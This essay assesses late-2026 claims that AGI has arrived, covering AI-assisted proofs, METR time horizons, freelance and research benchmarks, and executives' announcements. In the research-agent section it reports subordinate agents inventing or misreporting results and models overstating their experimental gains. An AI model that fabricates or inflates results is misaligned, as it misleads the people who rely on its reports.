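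ARC Prize doesn't call the result AGI, even though it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human can. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the organisation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The organisation stated this limit before any model had scored 1%, so it did not raise its standard in response to the result.

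The result does seriously weaken the view that language models have memory but no intelligence. Chollet had said in 2024 that memorisation fails when a system has to adapt to something new, and his own organisation designed these games to require that kind of adaptation.

### Theorems nobody had proved

An unsolved problem is an even fresher test than a private game, because no answer exists for a company to train on. AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Recalling a finished proof can't explain these results. But to judge how much the models contributed, we need to know who chose each problem, who had the main idea and how anyone knows the proof is right.

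The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and a famous prize problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer had checked it. OpenAI gave its agents the problem, and Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the general approach the agents used, called "forcing".

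The dispute is about how OpenAI came to use the approach. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Alpöge for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, and they had a breakthrough on 15 August, according to Willison. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the approach after hearing about their unpublished work. He argues that almost nobody else was trying it, and that a model given only the problem statement wouldn't find it within days. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

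If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a strategy that people gave them. OpenAI's account allows that the agents themselves picked a promising but little-used method from the published literature, which would have taken more judgement. On either account, people devised the method and the agents produced most of the long technical argument that made it work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution, which needs no outside force.

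The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero), except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic reported that in August Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a partial result about the zeros, building on earlier mathematicians' ideas. By his own account, Alpöge steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, one of which was itself new. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude then made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics.

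*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines how the argument runs:

1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes, and show that it stays below a ceiling throughout very long stretches of numbers.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would push the sum through that ceiling, so there can't be one.
3. Use a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros on the left as well.

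Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1, which uses a long chain of theta lifts, an existing technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says that Claude suggested how long the chain should be, roughly the square root of the length of the sum, and that this idea will astonish other mathematicians the most.

He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel checks every logical step. The kernel applies fixed rules literally, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts with a language model's statistical way of working. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the Lean version of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians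 mean by it, that the code runs without errors and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks gave the same result and that a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines by 25 November.

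The minimum spanning tree problem is less famous but more informative about where ideas come from. For example, a company that knows the cost of every possible cable link between a number of towns might need the cheapest set of links that joins them all. The obvious method is to sort the links by cost and keep adding the cheapest one that doesn't create a loop, but sorting takes longer than reading the list. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method whose expected running time is proportional to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. Whether a method without randomness could be as fast remained an open question for decades.

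On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that does. In a passage that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes on his blog, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The question was an old one, so the model didn't have to think of it. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument. The evidence for the model's part is their word, but researchers have a strong incentive to claim more of the credit for themselves, so their account is easy to believe.

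### Does it matter if the ideas are recombined?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued that the AI proofs of early 2026 came only from searching through known techniques. The same objection could apply to these proofs. It fits OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis to some extent. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that this earlier proof used many things people had already toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. After a first look, he thinks the full proof has "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the full proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

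But celebrated human proofs can also build on known techniques. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 with a technique that Richard Hamilton had introduced twenty years earlier, and people don't usually call his proof retrieval. The hard part was working out how to get past the problems that had stopped Hamilton. There are endless ways to combine known results, and nearly all are useless, so finding one that works can take a great deal of intelligence.

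In a March 2026 interview, before the outcome was known, Terence Tao said mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By that standard, a surprising enough combination counts. A critic who now says it doesn't should explain which human proofs would pass the stricter test.

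A better distinction is between proving statements and building theories. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, says that mathematicians know it is correct but don't yet know what it is. Mathematicians usually want a framework that explains why a statement is true. Hindustan Times compares this to negative numbers, because no calculator could have subtracted three from two until somebody had the concept. It is unclear whether Claude's proof contains anything of that kind, and finding out may take months or years. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still lacks a full written proof for thirteen of the steps it relies on.

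People also chose the problems. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, which another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Choosing a question that is both important and within reach is a skill, and these results give little evidence of whether the models have it, or of how well they do in subjects where no program can check the answer. An article in Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could settle the hardest questions in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

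### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test for the most demanding kind of novelty. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen, because most of the pieces of general relativity already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and by 1911 he had argued that gravity must bend light. The mathematics of curved spaces, much of it due to Riemann, existed too, although Einstein only took it up in 1912 with Marcel Grossmann's help. The idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time was still missing, as were the equations for how matter produces that curvature. So even general relativity was partly a new combination of existing ideas, though it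 required giving up the ordinary idea of a force.

Hassabis has proposed the test but has not reported a result. Some researchers already train models on old text, usually for other reasons. In December 2025, a group of historians and economists that includes Hans-Joachim Voth of the University of Zurich announced a family of such models, called Ranke-4B, whose earliest training cutoff is 1913. They built the models to study the past. With 4 billion weights and 80 billion tokens of training text, the models are tiny by current standards; Llama 3 trained on almost 200 times as much text. Nobody would learn anything if a model that small failed to discover general relativity, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a much better one in the usual way.

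Later knowledge could also leak in. A scanned book from 1905 may include a modern introduction, and examples written today to teach the model to answer questions may contain hints. The experimenters also know the answer and could unintentionally nudge the model towards it.

Marking the result would be easier than one might think. Astronomers knew by 1911 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives the extra turn per orbit as

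$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)}$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $a$ and $e$ describe the size and shape of the orbit, $G$ is the constant of gravity and $c$ is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ radians, and over the 415 orbits in a century it adds up to 43 arcseconds. A model could cheat here by adjusting a theory until it produced the known figure. It couldn't do that with starlight passing close to the Sun. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave a deflection of a little under 0.9 arcseconds, the finished theory gives 1.75, and nobody measured it until the eclipse of 1919.

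## How much correction do the models need on new work?

According to the memory view, a person has to keep correcting an LLM whenever its work is new. That can't be true of all new work, because by late 2026 models had proved famous theorems and won unfamiliar games with little or no help. But a program can check a proof, and a player can see on the screen whether a level is finished. Much paid work gives no such signal, so it is a better test of the claim.

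### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has argued since 2023 that LLMs can't be reliable over long pieces of work. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, each building on the ones before, and he thinks every piece carries some risk of taking the answer off course for good. If that risk is $e$ at each step, the chance of getting through $n$ steps without an error is

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step would complete 100 steps about 37% of the time, and would almost never complete 1,000.

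The obvious reply is that a model can notice a mistake and fix it. If it catches and fixes a share $c$ of its errors, the formula becomes

$$P = \big(1-e(1-c)\big)^n$$

If the model catches nine errors in ten, its chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%:

| Errors caught and fixed | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
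| 99 in 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in uncaught errors lets a model work ten times as long with the same reliability, and models seem to have improved in roughly this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the length of the tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR attributed this mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

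LeCun's argument was more convincing in 2023. *Process vs. Product*, written that year, points out that models learned from finished work. They read published novels and working code, but not the discarded drafts or the hours of debugging behind them, so they had few examples of anyone recovering from a mistake. Models have since practiced recovering from mistakes through reinforcement learning, which is how DeepSeek's model learned to check its own steps.

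Both formulas assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. The reply to LeCun also assumes that the model can undo the mistakes it detects, and that fixing one doesn't cause another.

These assumptions often fail in real work. Suppose a manager asks an agent for last year's sales, meaning the tax year, and the agent uses the calendar year. It may do every later step perfectly, and if it checks its work against the same misunderstanding, it will find nothing wrong. If the agent misreads one request in five this way and never notices, its success rate can't exceed 80%, however well it does the later steps. An agent can restore an old version of a file, but some mistakes, such as mistakenly emailing 4,000 customers, can't be undone.

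### How long a task the models can finish alone

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

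The horizons have grown from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the collection METR introduced in January 2026, only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

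METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving quickly where a computer could check the result, but they were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

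A 50% success rate would be too low for most jobs. In May, Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR has no figures for 95% or 99% success, even though reliability is the main problem with these systems. METR's reply to this general criticism is that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

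LeCun's formula gives a rough idea of what the missing figures might be. If errors strike at a constant rate and a model has a 50% horizon of $h$, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

If an agent had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its 80% horizon would be about five hours and its 99% horizon only 14 minutes. Someone who needed near certainty would have to check the work of even such a capable agent several times an hour.

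But METR's own results suggest that errors don't occur at a constant rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. Much of the failure came from tasks the model couldn't do, and less from random slips. An employer who could identify those tasks in advance would know which work to supervise, but the model's jagged ability makes them hard to predict.

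METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work in ways that favour the models. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of these differences: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and very few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. Because of this last feature, METR mostly tests models where errors are recoverable, which matters a good deal for the reply to LeCun. METR adds that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks on it.

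OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests how big the difference is. It estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Months before October, Opus 4.6 already had a 50% success rate on METR's 12-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that, at 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data.

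OpenAI's figures also count against a constant error rate. If the rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to 21%, but the agents succeeded 35% of the time. Success also varied with the type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

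### Amount, kind and persistence

The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that it succeeded, but that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a useful example because it leaves out most of what we would want to know.

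According to the story, Halperin supervised the work for three hours, but it's unclear what that involved. He may have been pointing out mistakes. He may equally have been choosing between two recordings of the same song, which only he could do, or typing passwords and approving actions that the software is designed not to take by itself. It's also unclear whether his corrections persisted, so that moving a second library the next day would have taken ten minutes.

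The village idiot in the comparison needs a lot of correction, on basic points, and will always need it. A model could fit one part of that description without fitting the others, just as a brilliant colleague with amnesia would need few corrections but would need the same ones every day.

In tests, models use computers better than Halperin's story might suggest, though far from perfectly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 75 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task.

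### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that clients paid for, in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

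*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that when the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later gave 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 acceptable results to about 99 in just over a year.

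This rise counts against the memory view, which implies that newer models should need correcting on unfamiliar work as often as older ones. But some of the improvement came from better harnesses, and developers may have trained their models on similar projects. In addition, the other models in Anthropic's comparison did much worse, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reaching about 21%.

Even with the best-scoring agent, a client would have good reason to complain about most projects. But the index measures how often an agent's work needs no correction, not how much correction the rest needs. An animation with a logo in the wrong shade of blue counts as a failure, though one comment from the client would fix it. So does an animation in which the characters' legs pass through the floor in every scene, when it may be quicker to hire somebody else. Human freelancers also send drafts and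 make changes, and few would want clients to judge them only on their first attempt.

An agent that usually fails can still save time, if its failures are easy to spot. Take a job that would take a person three hours, and an agent that gets it right 46% of the time. If checking the result takes 20 minutes and the person redoes every failure from scratch, the average cost is

$$20 + 0.54 \times 180 \approx 117 \text{ minutes}$$

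which saves about an hour. Once checking takes more than 83 minutes, the agent costs more time than it saves. Checking can be slow, because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take a lot of fixing, a problem TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions in its account of OpenAI's findings. OpenAI's researchers evidently think the agents are worth it. Asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff.

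Sometimes one person saves time by using a model and someone else has to correct the output. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American workers, which Jones also reports, 40% said that in the past month they had received poor AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo.

### Work at a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand his tasks over to AI, which failed at all of them. His colleagues then built a larger test, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as 11 realistic tasks for six models, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the background information and choose the right tools themselves, and the staff held them to the standard they expect of people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch*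 (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the criteria on average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, which came three weeks later. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

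If a model's work scores 82%, the amount of correction it needs depends on what the missing 18% consists of. An editor can add a missing axis label in a minute, but she has to start again if the article is about the wrong finding. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This weakens the reply to LeCun, which depends on models recognising their own mistakes. A model that fails to detect that its draft is worse than a person's has little basis for revising it.

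### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which nobody could have given the model the answer. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave each question to an agent, and asked the researchers who had written the papers to review what it wrote. One question was how the personas that LLMs adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that new data no longer resembles the data a certain kind of model relies on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further money for experiments and full access to the web.

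The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computing systems that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Subordinate agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the agent in charge caught it every time.

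Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by 24 hours and to ask for a rewrite because the papers were so hard to read. None of this concerned the research itself, so by that count the agents needed very little correction.

But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors', then dropped the ambitious ones after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had set aside about 42 hours to explore different approaches and stopped after five. Each agent finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

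The agents could send drafts to a reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in 14 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't collect better data. They caught the errors that mattered most and still didn't fix them, which is a problem for LeCun's critics, who write as if catching an error were enough.

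The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. The automatic reviewer's score may overstate its ability, because rejecting everything would have scored just as well. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness had nearly all the same problems, so they weren't peculiar to one model, but stronger models have come out since.

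Two other tests of AI research gave similar results. In one, which Epoch AI reported in October 2026, models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already seen the human method, so their work was no longer original.

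The other, by METR, used a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR roughly estimated that people had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, and that the two best improved speed by about 1% and 1.5%. Somebody had to check the results carefully to find that the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, though many weren't very original.

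Agents can go much longer without help when they have a definite target. In MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. In one of the largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days with no human intervention, according to the June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A long run can still fail, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 56% of the tasks. But the 19-day run suggests that agents don't need correction every few minutes on this kind of task.

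Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, had a similar experience with a less clearly defined task. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. From a single request, the model read the code that controls the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games. Mollick chose the example to show what the model could do, so it proves only that such results are possible.

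The studies differ in which aspect of correction they measure:

| Evidence | Amount | Kind | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Only whether the model needed none | No | No |
| OpenAI's estimates for its own research | Only whether the agent needed none | Partly, by type of task | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Only whether the agent needed none | No | No |
| Hong's tests at Epoch AI | How far the work fell short, but not the time to fix it | Yes | No |
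| Kirgis and colleagues | Three interventions, none of them about the research | Yes | Only within a single run |

The claim that people must *keep* correcting the models is mostly about persistence, which these studies hardly touch.

### Where a correction goes

Suppose a manager tells an agent that a client wants her invoices in euros. Because the agent's weights stay fixed, the correction lasts only while it is in the context window, unless the harness saves it in a note or the developer uses it to train a later model.

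Notes work well for a fact like the client's currency, but less well for a skill. If a junior analyst's manager sends back three reports because the main finding is buried on page six, the analyst has probably learned by the fourth to see which finding matters to this manager. A model can save the note "put the main finding first", but it still has to work out which finding that is, and Hong found that models struggle with this.

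A model may also fail to follow a note it has. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. Over the six days, the agents drifted from all of these rules, and both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them.

Retraining can teach a model a skill properly, but it does little for one user's needs, as with Cursor's pooled updates. Developers also have good privacy reasons not to train a shared model on one client's preferences.

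Developers have not solved continual learning, although they have found ways to manage without some of it. The best models can learn fast inside one context window, as Astra did in ARC Prize's games. But the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence so far that AI learns from repeated experience, which Epoch AI tests with EBR-bench, a benchmark built around the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. That issue came out before Astra and Fable 5.2, and one game can't show whether models learn from experience in office work.

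### New employees need correcting too

METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, because its human testers start without any background. Someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker. So a model that performs like a new employee every day may do well on METR's measure and still be frustrating to work with.

Plenty of new employees would need more correction than Fable 5.2 on most kinds of computer work, so the amount of correction doesn't separate models from people. The kind of correction is more informative. A model's mistakes about tax years and currencies are like a new employee's, because they come from missing information. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, however, failed even though they had read the objections to their papers and had the time and money to deal with them. But most people couldn't write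 a paper good enough for NeurIPS either, and doctoral students also persist with weak projects and mostly take years to learn when to start over.

Persistence is where people have the clearest advantage. Suppose a new employee makes 20 mistakes in her first week, and the number halves every week after that. Over her whole career in the job she will make about

$$20 + 10 + 5 + \dots = 40$$

mistakes. A model that makes 10 a week looks twice as good at first. But if nothing it learns lasts, it will have made 40 by the end of the fourth week and 520 by the end of the year. (These numbers are invented, and real employees don't stop making mistakes.) Good notes would put the model somewhere between these two cases.

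Models do have some advantages over people here. When the employee leaves, her replacement has to learn everything again, while a firm can give the same notes to a thousand copies of a model in a second. A correction that reaches the weights of the next version doesn't have to be taught again unless later training undoes it. In a firm with high turnover and good records, a model might already retain more than the employees do.

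To find out, someone would have to put a model and a new employee in the same job for six months, give both the same written guidance, and count how many of the corrections each receives repeat an earlier one. If repeated corrections fell as fast for the model as for the employee, it would no longer matter much that the model's weights hadn't changed.

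## How outsiders test claims that AGI has been reached

Several executives announced in 2026 that AGI had been reached, mostly pointing to a product. None based the claim on a trial in which a model and a new employee do the same job for months. Outsiders had to work out what each claim meant before they could test it.

### Three announcements

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2023 that AGI was about five years away, according to Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'*. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that we had already achieved it. He was using Fridman's standard, which was an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman called this standard perhaps ridiculous.

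In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang made the test easier to pass by pointing out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but "didn't say forever". He imagined an agent creating an app that a few billion people use for 50 cents each before it goes out of business. The app would need two billion customers, about a quarter of everyone alive, to bring in a billion dollars. Huang didn't name an agent that had done anything like this, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

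Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, points out that the test of building a business is narrower than most definitions of AGI, because passing it may not take every human ability. An agent could also pass by luck, for example if 10,000 agents each launched an app and one caught on.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left others to decide whether Astra qualified. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is much vaguer than the definition in the company's charter.

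Brockman didn't hold himself to either definition. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in remarks Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he told Stratechery that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". It is hard to see what evidence could refute that claim, since it doesn't commit him to a particular model or threshold.

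Three days after the launch, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. He gave no definition this time, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Shortly before, on an earnings call, he had described AGI as a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again again*.

### What the speakers stood to gain

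Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more would come online next. The head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", and Huang's post was a reply. OpenAI also has reasons to want people to think its models are the best. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) mentions that the company may sell shares to the public in 2027.

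Critics also have a stake in whether AGI has been reached. Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus is a best-selling author and leading sceptic who founded a machine learning company that Uber bought, according to the note introducing Marcus (2025), *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. If everyone agreed that AGI had arrived through LLMs, his reputation would suffer and organisations that design AGI tests would have less to do.

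*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, takes a position between the two men. It says that Astra meets the first of four stages of AGI that Forrester had described 13 months earlier. Forrester sells advice to companies, and the paper ends by inviting clients to book a session on what to do about it. Writing down the criteria in advance was good practice, but the first stage doesn't fit Forrester's own definition of AGI as software that acts autonomously across domains. That stage covers systems that work within one domain under close supervision, so a system could reach it without being general or autonomous.

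Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but he answered Huang with a list of ten tasks. The list is more demanding, but Marcus published it in December 2024, ten months before the definition, so he can't have invented it to exclude Astra.

A financial or professional interest is a good reason to check someone's evidence, but it doesn't show that the person is wrong or make the evidence any weaker.

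### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, responded to Huang and Brockman with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. So it collected the tests researchers had proposed over the decades and compared them with what was publicly known about Astra.

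The best direct evidence was ARC Prize's independent run of its puzzle games with the two harnesses. The society also listed OpenAI's own results for mathematics, computer use and office work. These ranged from a nearly perfect score on FrontierMath to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests agents on business tasks that involve several applications.

The society's table relies on earlier GPT models for two of the best-known tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers can't explain from its design. That test may be too easy for LLMs, since nobody can fully trace how a large network produces even an ordinary answer.

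Using an older model's result assumes that the newer model is at least as good at everything. That assumption is probably safe for casual conversation, but Astra did worse than its predecessor on several other tests.

The society says Astra has not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Some proposed tests require a body. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. In the Robot Student Test, a machine has to take a university degree alongside human students. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures the share of paid human jobs a machine could do acceptably, which is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's launch results for Astra don't include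 any of these tests.

The report also points out that it matters which system produced a result. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. Someone who credits Astra with finding the proof is treating the two systems as one, and no such combined system is on sale.

The society concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that there will ever be a single test, because of the word "general". He told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

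### Levels and percentages

If no single test is enough, one can score a system on many abilities and combine the results. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper, rates breadth and performance separately. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance falls into one of five levels:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
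| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

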